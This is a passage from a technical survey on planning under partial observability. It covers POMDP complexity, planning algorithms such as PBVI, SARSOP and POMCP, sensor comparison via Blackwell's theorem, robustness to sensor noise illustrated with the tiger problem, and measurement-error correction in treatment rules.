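In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that the explosion comes from the problem itself, not just from these algorithms. An ordinary MDP can be solved in polynomial time, so the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. With partial observation and a finite number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Almost all computer scientists expect PSPACE-complete problems to take more than polynomial time.

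If the agent gets no readings, the problem is NP-complete, which is thought to be easier than PSPACE-complete. A plan is then a fixed list of actions, which is short enough to write down and check. With readings, a plan may need a different continuation after every possible history. Planning is easy with perfect sensors, so the hardest problems are those with sensors that are informative but imperfect.

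PSPACE-completeness describes the worst case. It implies that no efficient method is likely to solve every POMDP, but it does not show that any particular POMDP is hard. For someone building an agent, a more important result from the same paper is that, even with unlimited time to prepare, most likely no agent could carry out an optimal policy in every POMDP using polynomial time and memory while it acts. The belief is easy to update, so the hard part is using it to choose the best action.

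Finding a slightly suboptimal policy is also hard in general. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) note in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* that the 1987 proof showed hardness only for extremely accurate approximations, but later proofs extended it to a constant error. Limiting the policy's size helps only a little. Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, and *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* proves that finding the best policy with a small description is complete for NP^PP, a class between NP and PSPACE.

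When a process has no fixed end, no algorithm can always decide whether a POMDP has a policy whose value reaches a given threshold, with or without discounting. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved this in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*.

With discounting, the result matters much less in practice than it may seem to. No reward in the tiger problem exceeds 100 in absolute value, so with γ = 0.95 everything after step 194 is worth less than 0.1 in total. An algorithm can stop there, or later for more accuracy, and get as close to the optimum as the designer likes, given enough time. It may still be unable to settle the yes-or-no question if the threshold exactly equals the best value, because every approximation leaves some doubt about which side of the threshold the true value is on.

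Without discounting, distant rewards may never become negligible, and Madani and colleagues' proof then also applies to approximation. For rewards averaged over an unlimited future, *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (2024) attributes the main analytical difficulty to the lack of the contraction property, which makes errors shrink at each step under discounting.

### Planning for the beliefs that occur

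An agent starts from one belief and may reach few others. In the tiger problem, an agent that starts at 0.50 and follows the best policy only ever holds five beliefs: 0.03, 0.15, 0.50, 0.85 and 0.97. Methods that scaled to larger problems concentrate on the beliefs an agent is likely to reach.

Earlier researchers had tried planning for an evenly spaced grid of beliefs. White describes William Lovejoy's version, which computes one vector for each grid point. For every action and reading, the algorithm finds the belief that would follow and chooses the old vector that is best there. It combines these choices by the formula above and keeps the vector for the best action, so the list never has more vectors than the grid has points. The result is a lower bound on the optimal value, because leaving out vectors can't raise the upper edge.

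The weakness is that the grid grows quickly with the number of states. If probabilities are in steps of 0.1, two states need 11 points, ten need 92,378, and a hundred need about 43 trillion.

In 2003 Joelle Pineau, Geoffrey Gordon and Sebastian Thrun replaced the grid with reachable beliefs in point-based value iteration (PBVI). The algorithm starts from the agent's initial belief and simulates each action to find which beliefs may follow. It adds the beliefs farthest from those it already has, updates the vectors, and repeats. On the five beliefs of the tiger problem, updates of this kind approach the exact optimal values, because the best policy never leaves those beliefs. PBVI's main demonstration was Tag, in which a robot chases an opponent it sees only when both are in the same square.

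SARSOP, which Hanna Kurniawati, David Hsu and Wee Sun Lee published in 2008, is designed to sample only the beliefs that an optimal policy would reach. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value and stops exploring an action once its upper bound is below another action's lower bound. The bounds also show how much improvement is still possible. If a policy has a value of 18 and the upper bound is 20, no policy with the same sensor can beat it by more than 2, even if the exact optimum is unknown.

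Averaging the optimal values of the fully observed MDP over the belief gives a simple upper bound on the optimal value. Cassandra and colleagues describe a shortcut that uses these averages to choose actions, as if all uncertainty would vanish after the next step. The shortcut therefore gives no value to information. An operator who used it on Ross's machine would never pay for an inspection, because an inspection costs more than a period of running and changes the machine in the same way.

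With an online method, the agent plans from its current belief, takes one action, observes the result and plans again, rather than computing a full policy in advance. POMCP, which David Silver and Joel Veness introduced in 2010, represents the belief as a collection of sampled states. It repeatedly picks one of these states, simulates a series of actions and readings from it, and builds a tree of the resulting histories. It simulates actions that have done well so far more often, but still tries the others sometimes. It needs only a simulator, not tables of T and Z.

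After the real reading arrives, POMCP keeps only the simulated states that produced the same reading. An unexpected reading may leave few or none, so POMCP is especially vulnerable if its simulator understates how often the sensor fails.

DESPOT, published in 2013 by Adhiraj Somani, Nan Ye, David Hsu and Wee Sun Lee, limits the tree differently, by fixing a number of random scenarios in advance, each of which determines the outcome of any series of actions. With 5 actions and 30 readings, a full tree has about 76 billion histories after five steps, while a tree built from 500 scenarios has at most about 1.6 million. The algorithm also penalises complicated policies, which might fit the sampled scenarios well but do badly in others.

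| Method | Problem | States | Actions | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness algorithm, 1994 | Largest test problem | 23 | 4 | 11 |
| PBVI, 2003 | Tag | 870 | 5 | 30 |
| POMCP, 2010 | Battleship on a 10 × 10 board | About 10^18 | 100 | 2 |
| POMCP, 2010 | Pac-Man with limited senses | About 10^56 | 4 | 1,024 |

The number of states is only a rough guide to difficulty. In Battleship, for example, the ships never move, so each shot permanently rules out some of the possible layouts. A good score in Pac-Man does not show how close the program is to the best possible policy. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, observe that the established algorithms either may take exponential time or do not guarantee the quality of the result.

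### When a good sensor makes planning easier

Golowich and colleagues found a condition on the sensor alone under which both guarantees are possible. Each belief implies a probability for every sensor reading. The condition, which they call observability, requires that for any two beliefs, the total variation distance between their reading probabilities is at least a fixed fraction κ of the distance between the beliefs. A perfect sensor has κ = 1 and a useless one has κ = 0. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has κ = 1/2. Listening in the tiger problem has κ = 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7.

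A sensor can distinguish every pair of states and still have κ = 0. Suppose it always reads A in state 1, always reads B in state 2, and reads A or B with equal probability in state 3. Any two states give different distributions of readings, but an agent that is sure of state 3 expects the same readings as one that assigns equal probability to states 1 and 2. Golowich and colleagues prove that planning stays hard if the condition covers only pairs of states.

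Observability matters because the readings gradually correct a wrong starting belief. In the tiger problem, suppose one agent starts with a belief of 0.50 that the tiger is on the left and another with 0.90. Once both have heard four more growls on the left than on the right, their beliefs are 0.9990 and 0.9999. Golowich and colleagues show that if one belief is correct and the other starts out uniform, the expected gap between them after t steps is at most (1 − κ⁴)^t times the number of states. The gap is the sum of the absolute differences over all states.

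The proof tracks the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. A change of state never increases the divergence between the two beliefs. A single reading can increase it, but on average readings reduce it by the divergence between the two predictions of the reading, and observability guarantees that the predictions differ. This argument alone guarantees only that the gap between the beliefs shrinks slowly, so the memory needed could be longer than the whole problem. The faster rate comes from also analysing how much the divergence varies from reading to reading.

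An agent can therefore nearly match the best policy while remembering only its most recent actions and readings. The planning algorithm assumes a uniform belief some steps back, updates it with the actions and readings since then, and computes the best action for each possible recent history. The following figures are calculated from the bound, assuming two states and a final gap of 0.01.

| κ | Steps of memory that are enough |
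|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 83 |
| 0.1 | About 53,000 |

These guarantees are for the worst case, and beliefs in a particular problem may converge much sooner. For a fixed κ, the memory grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size and of the required accuracy. The running time is then quasi-polynomial, meaning that its exponent grows logarithmically instead of staying fixed as in polynomial time. Polynomial time is provably impossible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, a widely held assumption that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve.

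The result does not make the algorithm practical. Even the small tiger problem, with 3 actions and 2 readings, has about 3.7 × 10^15 possible records of 20 steps. But the result does explain why short memories often work well. Golowich and colleagues argue that a system's dynamics are often fixed, while designers can raise κ by improving or adding sensors.

*Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) applies the same short-memory result to agents that must learn the model as they go. Later theoretical work on reinforcement learning, including *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) and *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), also builds on the condition.

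Dobson and colleagues weakened the requirement in November 2026. They call a sensor ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from a single reading is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state. For any fixed ρ, planning again takes quasi-polynomial time, with an exponent proportional to 1/ρ. Their algorithm relies on at least one recent guess probably being correct. With ρ = 1/2, the chance that ten guesses in a row are wrong is at most 1 in 1,024. If the agent knew which guess was correct, it could ignore everything before that guess. Since it doesn't, the algorithm keeps a probability for each possible time of the last correct guess.

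This argument does not require beliefs to converge, so it covers more sensors. In the three-state example above, κ is 0 but ρ is 1/2, because after either reading the rule guesses state 3 half the time and otherwise guesses the state that always gives that reading. Decodability is also easier to check, since a linear program finds the largest ρ for a given sensor in polynomial time, while Dobson and colleagues prove that finding the largest κ is NP-hard.

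Sensors with few possible readings still do badly by this measure, because a guessing rule's success rates, summed over all states, cannot exceed the number of readings. For a robot with 100 possible positions and 4 possible readings, ρ is therefore at most 0.04.

Both conditions must hold at every step, which is a serious restriction when an agent must give up reward to get information. In the tiger problem, the growl after a door opens is uninformative, so κ is 0 at that step and the theorem of Golowich and colleagues does not apply. It also does not cover Ross's machine, which gives no reading while it runs. Decodability is less strict, because a blind guess between two states is right half the time, but with many states a blind guess is almost always wrong. Both guarantees depend on the agent's least informative step, even if another action would give an excellent reading.

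## How much does sensor noise cost, and what should a policy be compared with?

The loss from sensor noise is the gap between the best expected reward with a perfect sensor and the best with the noisy one. A deployed policy may lose more than this, and some even do worse when their sensor improves.

### When one sensor is better than another

Suppose an agent in the tiger problem hears 85% of growls on the correct side, and a faulty earpiece then reverses one growl in seven at random. The agent now hears correctly with probability 0.85 × 6/7 + 0.15 × 1/7 = 0.75. Statisticians call the earpiece's signal a garbling of the original, meaning the original signal after random scrambling that does not depend on the true state.

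An agent with 85% hearing accuracy can imitate one with 75% accuracy by reversing one growl in seven at random, which would earn it the same expected reward. Its best expected reward is therefore at least as high as the other agent's. The agent with 75% accuracy cannot imitate the other, because randomly reversing growls would not make them more accurate.

David Blackwell proved the harder converse in two papers, published in 1951 and 1953. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) states the theorem for finitely many states and readings. Sensor B is a garbling of sensor A exactly when A is at least as useful as B in every single-agent decision problem. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) defines a sensor's usefulness as the average reward over all readings when the agent works out its belief from each reading and takes the best action for that belief.

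Many pairs of sensors have no ranking that holds for all costs. Suppose half of a set of machines are bad and two inspectors check them. The first never misses a bad machine but reports a fault in 30% of the good ones. The second never raises a false alarm but misses 30% of the bad ones. Neither inspector's reports are a garbling of the other's. If a missed fault costs 10 and an unnecessary repair costs 1, following the first inspector's reports costs an average of 0.15 per machine. With the second inspector, the operator does best to ignore the reports and repair every machine, at an average cost of 0.50. Swapping the two costs reverses the ranking.

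A single number for a sensor's quality can therefore mislead. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) points out that one sensor can carry more information than another without being better in Blackwell's sense.

### From one decision to many

If the choice of sensor does not affect the system itself, the imitation argument also holds over many steps in a POMDP, because the agent can scramble each reading as it arrives. Vikram Krishnamurthy's *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) proves the result differently, from the shape of the value function.

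The proof starts from the fact that the belief after a garbled reading is an average of the beliefs that the original readings would have produced. After one growl, for example, the agent with 75% hearing has a belief of 0.75, which is 6/7 of 0.85 plus 1/7 of 0.15. Because the optimal value function is convex, the value of the average belief is at most the average value of the separate beliefs (Jensen's inequality). So whenever the more informative sensor gives at least as much immediate reward, the agent should use it, and can decide this without planning.

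Engineers apply the same reasoning to bridges and harbours. Andriotis, Papakonstantinou and Chatzi (2019), in *Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments*, compare the expected lifetime cost of a structure under different observation schemes. They define the value of information as the saving from having inspections available, and the value of monitoring as the further saving from using permanent sensors instead of optional inspection visits. They prove that neither value can be negative under the optimal POMDP policy, but that this need not hold under the locally optimal policies that owners usually adopt. A sensor's estimated value can therefore be zero or negative simply because the maintenance plan uses it poorly.

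### Why a fixed policy can lose from a better sensor

Monahan reports that, before 1982, Chelsea White and Harrington found conditions under which the value of a given policy, optimal or not, does not fall as the observations improve. In *Partially Observed, Multi-objective Markov Games*, Chang, Erera and White (2014) require that the worse sensor's information matrix equal the better sensor's multiplied by a matrix of scrambling probabilities. They also warn that better information does not always help.

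The policy must also meet a condition. If it chooses actions from a correctly updated belief, it is enough that its value is convex in that belief, because Jensen's inequality then applies to its value as it does to the optimal value.

A simple rule for the tiger problem fails this condition. Suppose that the agent plays once, without discounting, and opens a door as soon as its belief about the tiger's side passes 0.90, the threshold that is best when only one action remains. If it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time, one growl gives a belief of only 0.85, so it keeps listening until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other, and earns 4.0 on average. If its accuracy improves to 91%, one growl gives a belief of 0.91, so it opens a door after the first growl. Its average reward falls to −0.9, while the best possible average reward rises from 5.2 to 6.5.

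The agent's beliefs are correct throughout, but its threshold is wrong. With 85% hearing, the rule is worth more than 5 when the agent's belief is just below 0.90, because the agent listens again. Just above 0.90, the agent opens the door, which is worth −1. The optimal value function is convex in the belief, so it cannot have such a drop at a belief between 0 and 1.

Finite-state controllers respond to the readings themselves, so better observations can also make them perform worse. Ortiz, Erera and White (2013), in *State observation accuracy and finite-memory policy performance*, give a simple procedure for checking whether better observations would help or harm a particular controller, provided that errors are already rare. They intend it for people deciding whether to pay for better sensors.

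### Scoring the tiger problem

The tiger problem is small enough to work out the cost of noise exactly. The agent plays one game, pays 1 for each growl and does not discount. It listens until one side leads by n growls and then opens the opposite door. If each growl is correct with probability q, the chance that the agent opens the safe door is

P = rⁿ / (1 + rⁿ), where r = q / (1 − q)

Each growl moves the lead towards the tiger's true side by 2q − 1 on average. When the agent stops, the lead is n on the correct side with probability P and n on the wrong side otherwise, so its average is n(2P − 1). The average number of growls is therefore n(2P − 1) / (2q − 1). With a hearing accuracy of 85% and n = 3, P is 0.9945 and the agent listens 4.24 times on average. Opening the door is worth 9.40 on average, and subtracting 1 for each listen leaves 5.16.

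| Lead before opening | Safe door, 85% hearing | Average growls | Expected reward | Safe door, 75% hearing | Average growls | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 1.00 | −7.50 | 0.750 | 1.00 | −18.50 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 2.68 | 3.99 | 0.900 | 3.20 | −4.20 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 4.24 | 5.16 | 0.964 | 5.57 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 5.70 | 4.19 | 0.988 | 7.80 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 7.14 | 2.84 | 0.996 | 9.92 | −0.37 |

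With 85% hearing, it is best to open a door once one side leads by three growls. The best lead was two in the endless, discounted game, where each extra growl also delays later games. An agent with perfect hearing listens once and opens the right door, for a reward of 9. The noise in 85% hearing therefore lowers the expected reward by 3.84, which is the most an optimal agent should give up per game for perfect hearing.

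Now suppose the agent's hearing accuracy falls to 75% without anyone noticing. It still opens a door at a lead of three, but it has to listen longer to reach that lead, and it meets the tiger in one game out of 28 instead of one out of 183. Its expected reward falls from 5.16 to 0.50, a loss of 4.66. Even an agent that knew about the change could earn only 0.85, by waiting for a lead of four. So the worse sensor accounts for 4.31 of the loss, and the outdated rule for only 0.35.

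The designer can use this split to decide what to repair. Retuning the rule would recover about 8% of the loss, and recovering the rest would require a better sensor. After a smaller decline, to 80%, retuning would recover nothing, because a lead of three is still best. *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (Demirci, Kara and Yüksel, 2025) derives upper bounds on the loss from using a wrong model in general POMDPs.

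### Four yardsticks

Researchers and engineers judge agents with noisy sensors against various standards, and the tiger problem shows how much these can differ. The table gives the expected reward under each standard. The deployed policy is the lead-of-three rule.

| Hearing | Optimum without noise | POMDP optimum | Best memoryless policy | Deployed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
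| 85% | 9 | 5.16 | −7.50 | 5.16 |
| 75% | 9 | 0.85 | −18.50 | 0.50 |

The memoryless agent can do no better than act on the first growl. Listening again at random would add to its listening penalty without improving its odds, because without memory each new growl is as likely to be wrong as the last.

Only a comparison with the POMDP optimum for the actual sensor shows how much a designer could still gain by changing the policy. At 75% hearing, that gain is 0.35. The deployed policy also falls 8.5 short of noise-free performance and beats the best memoryless policy by 19, but these gaps can make it look much worse or better designed than it is. The gap between the POMDP optimum and the best memoryless policy measures the value of memory, which is zero with perfect hearing and 12.66 at 85% hearing.

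The deployed policy is also suboptimal with perfect hearing, because it listens three times when once would be enough. An agent designed for a noisy sensor loses reward by being too cautious if the sensor turns out to be good.

Where the POMDP optimum is too hard to compute, an upper bound such as SARSOP's can take its place.

### Noise that was absent from training

Many learned policies are not exposed to sensor noise until they are in use. For example, a designer may train a controller in a simulator that reports the exact state, then install it in a machine whose sensor errors nobody has measured. Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues model this situation in *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (2024), which first appeared as *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (2022).

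Their "observationally disturbed MDP" is a POMDP in which each reading is itself a state. When the true state is x, the agent reads y with probability T(y | x), where T is an unknown noise kernel (the sensor model, not the transition function). The noise changes only what the agent sees. The policy π is memoryless and may be random, and π(x, u) is the probability of taking action u after reading x.

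Since the agent applies its policy to the wrong state some of the time, its behaviour in state x is an average over everything it might read there:

⟨π, T⟩(x, u) = Σ_y T(y | x) π(y, u)

Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the policy that results from acting on noisy readings the disturbed policy. For example, an operator might repair a machine when its gauge reads "bad" and run it when the gauge reads "good". If the gauge is right 85% of the time, the disturbed policy runs a good machine with probability 0.85 and repairs it with probability 0.15. The effect is the same as if the gauge were always right and the operator randomly took the opposite action 15% of the time.

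If J(π) is the expected discounted reward of a policy on clean readings, its robustness regret is

ρ(π, T) = J(π) − J(⟨π, T⟩)

that is, the reward the policy loses when the noise arrives. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call a policy maximally robust if its regret is zero. An optimal policy can never gain from noise, so its regret is at least zero, but a bad policy's regret may be negative.

### Which policies lose nothing

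Jarne Ornia and colleagues' inclusion theorem arranges four sets of policies, each contained in the next.

| Set of policies | What defines it |
|---|---|
| Constant | The policy acts the same way in every state |
| Fixed points of the noise | The disturbed policy is identical to the original |
| Zero disadvantage | Acting once on a misread state, and on clean readings afterwards, costs nothing on average in any state |
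| Maximally robust | The robustness regret is zero |

A constant policy is a fixed point because averaging identical rules gives the same rule. Useful policies can also be fixed points. Suppose a sensor confuses position 1 with 2, and 3 with 4, but never mixes up the two pairs. These errors don't affect any policy that does the same in 1 as in 2, and the same in 3 as in 4. If a chain of possible misreadings connects every state with every other, only the constant policies are fixed points.

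At a fixed point, acting on a misread state changes nothing, so the disadvantage is zero. Discounting then makes the regret zero too. If a single misreading causes no loss, the gap between a policy's clean and noisy values in any state equals γ times the average gap in the states that follow. The largest gap is therefore at most γ times itself, and because γ is below 1, it must be zero.

How much larger the outer sets are depends on the rewards. If every action in every state earns the same reward, all policies are maximally robust. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that for some reward functions, the outer sets contain only the fixed points.

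### Why low regret is not enough

The tiger problem shows why robustness regret is a weak measure of quality. The table compares five rules with perfect hearing and with 85% accurate hearing. Three use at most one growl. The two lead rules need memory, so the memoryless theory doesn't cover them, but their regret is calculated by the same subtraction.

| Rule | Reward, perfect hearing | Reward, 85% hearing | Robustness regret | Shortfall from POMDP optimum at 85% |
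|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always open the left door | −45 | −45 | 0 | 50.2 |
| Open the door the first growl comes from | −101 | −84.5 | −16.5 | 89.7 |
| Open the door opposite the first growl | 9 | −7.5 | 16.5 | 12.7 |
| Wait for a lead of two | 8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Wait for a lead of three | 7 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 0 |

An agent that always opens the left door has zero regret at any noise level because it ignores what it hears. An agent that goes to the door where it hears the first growl gets more reward with noise, because some errors send it to the safe door. Regret measures only how much a policy's reward depends on accurate readings, so a policy can have low regret because its reward is low even without noise.

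Jarne Ornia and colleagues avoid this by limiting how much clean reward a policy may give up. The designer sets a tolerance ε, rules out every policy whose clean reward is more than ε below the best, and looks for the policy with the least regret among the rest. Any sensible tolerance excludes the agent that always opens the left door, because its clean reward is 54 below the best.

The choice of the tolerance ε then matters a great deal. In the tiger problem, a tolerance of 1% of the best clean reward leaves only the rule that trusts the first growl, which earns −7.5 at 85% hearing. A tolerance of 2 units of reward also admits the lead-of-three rule, which is the best rule at that level of noise. The stricter tolerance excludes it because the limit applies to reward on clean readings, where a second growl adds no information and listening for it lowers the reward. A designer who does not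 know how noisy the sensor will be cannot tell from the training data which tolerance is right.

### Lexicographic training

The training method of Jarne Ornia and colleagues is called lexicographic because it ranks reward first and robustness second, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and uses the second letter only to order words that share the first. It works with any policy-gradient algorithm, a type of reinforcement learning that repeatedly adjusts a policy's parameters in the direction that raises the estimated reward.

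The true noise is unknown, so the designer chooses a noise model. At each step the agent acts on the clean state x, and the algorithm also draws a perturbed version y of that state. It then adjusts the policy to bring its action probabilities at x closer to those at y. A multiplier sets the weight of this goal relative to reward, and it shifts weight back to reward whenever the reward falls below the permitted level.

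The invented noise must have only constant policies as its fixed points, as uniform or Gaussian noise added to every state does. Constant policies are fixed points of every noise kernel, so a policy that moves closer to them also moves closer to the fixed points of the true noise, whatever that noise is. If the original algorithm converges to a best policy, the combined algorithm converges to a policy within ε of it.

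This guarantee covers the clean reward. The matching guarantee for robustness is much weaker. It ensures only that the policy is no further from the fixed points of the true noise than from the nearest constant policy, and that distance is always large for a policy that must do opposite things in two states. The second goal also favours ignoring the sensor, and only the limit on lost reward counteracts this. *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* describes switching the robustness term on only after a third of the training, since otherwise the result was a constant policy.

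Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested the method on three small grid worlds, two with lava to avoid and one with moving obstacles. They set the tolerance at 1% of the reward, trained ten agents with each algorithm and reported the median agent over 50 runs. The table compares PPO, PPO with lexicographic training on uniform noise, and SA-PPO, which Zhang and colleagues designed for adversarial errors.

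| Task | Readings in use | PPO | Lexicographic PPO | SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | Clean | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| LavaGap | Uniform noise | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| LavaGap | Gaussian noise | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| LavaCrossing | Clean | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| LavaCrossing | Uniform noise | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| LavaCrossing | Gaussian noise | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| DynamicObstacles | Clean | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
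| DynamicObstacles | Uniform noise | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| DynamicObstacles | Gaussian noise | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The method makes a policy much more robust to random noise, with almost no loss of performance on clean readings. In LavaCrossing, uniform noise lowered the performance of plain PPO by 0.45 and that of the lexicographic version by 0.01. Such tasks suit the method because a single wrong step into the lava ends the run, and routes of nearly equal length can differ greatly in how often they risk that step.

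The uniform noise in the test was the same as in training, so those rows are weak evidence of how an agent handles unknown noise. The Gaussian rows are a fairer test for an agent trained on uniform noise, and it did well on them. Agents trained on Gaussian noise also coped with uniform noise, scoring 0.93, 0.89 and 0.61 on the three tasks, against 0.80, 0.50 and 0.23 for plain PPO.

Results with a second algorithm, A2C, were more modest. In DynamicObstacles under uniform noise, lexicographic training on that noise raised the score from 0.27 to 0.43. A variant that penalises the noise disadvantage directly reached 0.56, but Jarne Ornia and colleagues have no proof that it converges. Against adversarial readings, SA-PPO beat lexicographic PPO on all three tasks.

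Lexicographic PPO still loses 0.14 to uniform noise in DynamicObstacles. None of these experiments includes the POMDP optimum, so we can't tell from the scores whether a better policy would have lost less. Jarne Ornia and colleagues expect methods that learn a model could do better where no guarantee is needed, because a policy without a model has no simple way to filter out the noise.

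## How does the statistics of measurement error bear on decisions?

Statisticians have long studied how measurement errors distort conclusions drawn from data. Their work includes a formula for estimating a state from a noisy sensor reading and an explanation of why a rule learned from noisy records may fail when the readings later become more accurate. Many of the examples come from medicine, where the policy is a rule for choosing a treatment based on a patient's measurements.

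### Two kinds of error

In the classical model, a reading W is the true value X plus an error U that averages zero and does not depend on the truth:

W = X + U

Repeated readings from a blood pressure cuff, a bathroom scale or a laboratory test scatter roughly around the patient's true value. *Measurement Error and Precision Medicine* (Spicker and Wallace, 2019) also considers multiplicative errors, where the reading is W = X × U, X is the true value and U averages 1, so larger true values tend to have larger errors.

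In the Berkson model, which the statistician Joseph Berkson described in 1950, the truth scatters around the recorded value instead:

X = W + U

Here U does not depend on W. This kind of error arises when someone sets or assigns a value rather than reading it. An oven set to 180 degrees may be at 176 or 183, and an infusion pump delivers slightly more or less than its setting. A study may assign everyone in a district the pollution level at the nearest monitoring station, although each resident breathes somewhat different air.

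Like a POMDP's observation function, the classical model gives the probability of each reading for a given true state, so an agent must combine it with an earlier belief to estimate the state. The Berkson model gives the probability of each true state for a given recorded value, which is already a belief. If the recorded temperature of the oven is 180 degrees, the best estimate of its true temperature is also 180 degrees.

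### Why noise flattens a slope

Suppose an outcome Y follows the line α + βX, plus random variation, and a researcher who has only the readings fits a line to Y against W. The slope of the fitted line is the covariance of W and Y divided by the variance of W. Under classical error, U has nothing to do with Y, so the covariance is β Var(X). The variance of W is Var(X) + Var(U), so

fitted slope = β × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(U))

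Statisticians call this shrinkage "attenuation". Many of the patients with the highest readings have them partly by chance. Their outcomes are typical of patients with lower true values, so the fitted line is too flat. Under Berkson error the covariance is β Var(W), and dividing by Var(W) gives exactly β, so the error makes the estimated slope of a straight line less precise but does not bias it.

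### From a reading to a best estimate

Suppose that true blood pressure in a population averages 130 with a variance of 100, and that a cuff has an error variance of 25. The ratio in the formula is 100/125 = 0.8. On average, only 80% of the distance between a reading and the population mean reflects a real difference. For a patient with a reading of 150, the best estimate of the true pressure is therefore

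130 + 0.8 × (150 − 130) = 146

A doctor who wants to treat patients whose true blood pressure is above 148 will treat this patient if they take the reading at face value, even though the best estimate of the patient's true pressure is below 148. If true pressures and measurement errors are both normally distributed, the chance that this patient's true pressure is above 148 is about one in three.

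Regression calibration applies this formula to a whole dataset. It replaces each reading with the best estimate of the true value, and the analysis then proceeds as usual. With normal distributions, the formula is also a single belief update for a hidden state that does not change. The agent starts with a belief that has mean 130 and variance 100, and weights the old mean and the new reading by one over their variances:

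(130/100 + 150/25) / (1/100 + 1/25) = 7.3 / 0.05 = 146

The new belief has a variance of 1/0.05 = 20. The Kalman filter, a standard tool in control engineering, repeats this step for a state that changes over time.

More readings move the estimate closer to their average. Two readings that average 150 give an estimated true pressure of 147.8, and three give 148.5, which is enough to justify treatment. Extra readings help in this way only if their errors are independent. Spicker and Wallace note that blood pressure is typically higher in clinics, and repeating the measurement there does not remove an error that is the same every time. The estimate also depends on the population. In a clinic whose patients have an average true pressure of 160, a reading of 150 gives an estimate of 152, so the same patient should receive treatment.

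### Noise in the data and noise in use

Noise can affect the data a designer learns a rule from, the readings a doctor later applies it to, or both. To compare these cases, suppose treatment does one point of good for every unit by which a patient's true pressure exceeds 148, and one point of harm for every unit below.

With exact data, a regression of the benefit on blood pressure gives the correct cutoff of 148. With noisy data, the same regression gives a benefit of 0.8W − 122, where W is the reading, so the cutoff is 152.5. The slope misstates how blood pressure affects the benefit, but the cutoff is correct for noisy readings because a reading of 152.5 implies a true pressure of 148.

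The table gives the expected total benefit per 1,000 patients from the population above.

| Rule | Exact readings in use | Noisy readings in use |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from exact data: treat above 148 | 143 | 10 |
| Learned from noisy data, uncorrected: treat above 152.5 | 97 | 73 |
| Learned from corrected data: treat if the best estimate is above 148 | 143 | 73 |

Noise in the readings used for treatment decisions lowers the best possible benefit from 143 to 73, and no rule based on a single reading can avoid that loss. A doctor who applies the cutoff of 148 to raw readings loses most of the remaining benefit, because many of the patients treated have a true pressure that is too low. The uncorrected rule does as well as the corrected one on noisy readings, but it loses about a third of the benefit on exact readings because it leaves patients between 148 and 152.5 untreated.

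A rule learned from noisy data therefore needs no correction if future readings have the same errors and come from the same population. If either changes, the rule may be wrong. For example, in a population with an average true pressure of 140 and the same variances, the right cutoff for raw readings is 150 instead of 152.5.

### Treatment rules learned from noisy readings

Spicker and Wallace studied treatment in stages, where a doctor chooses again after seeing how the patient responded. They estimated treatment rules with a weighted regression that balances treated and untreated patients, first with the uncorrected readings and then with readings corrected by regression calibration.

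In one set of simulations, each study had 10,000 patients, two noisy readings at each of two stages, and a treatment effect that rose by 1 for each unit of the true measurement. At the first stage, the true value had a variance of 1 and each reading had an error variance of 0.25. Averaging the two readings halves the error variance to 0.125, so the attenuation formula predicts a slope of 1/1.125, or 0.889. The uncorrected analysis gave a slope of 0.886, and the corrected analysis gave 0.996. The table shows the first-stage results for other kinds of error.

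| Errors in both readings | Uncorrected slope | Corrected slope |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 0.25 | 0.886 | 0.996 |
| Nearly normal, variance 1.25 | 0.613 | 0.996 |
| Multiplied by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.996 | 1.037 |
| Multiplied by a gamma-distributed factor with mean 1 and variance 1 | 0.857 | 1.284 |

The correction works very well for additive errors, even large ones. With strong multiplicative errors it overshoots, and the corrected slope is further from the truth than the uncorrected one. The correction was also less accurate when doctors' treatment choices were modelled poorly. In one such case the corrected slope was 1.11, while the uncorrected slope was 0.99 because the modelling mistake and the attenuation happened to cancel.

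Spicker and Wallace then tested the rules on new patients in 10,000 simulated studies, each with 1,000 patients for learning the rule and 5,000 for applying it. The corrected rules chose the best treatment more often on average, and at worst did about as well as the uncorrected ones. The correction helped most when the new patients' true values were available. The uncorrected estimates also varied more from study to study, so a single study was more likely to produce a poor rule.

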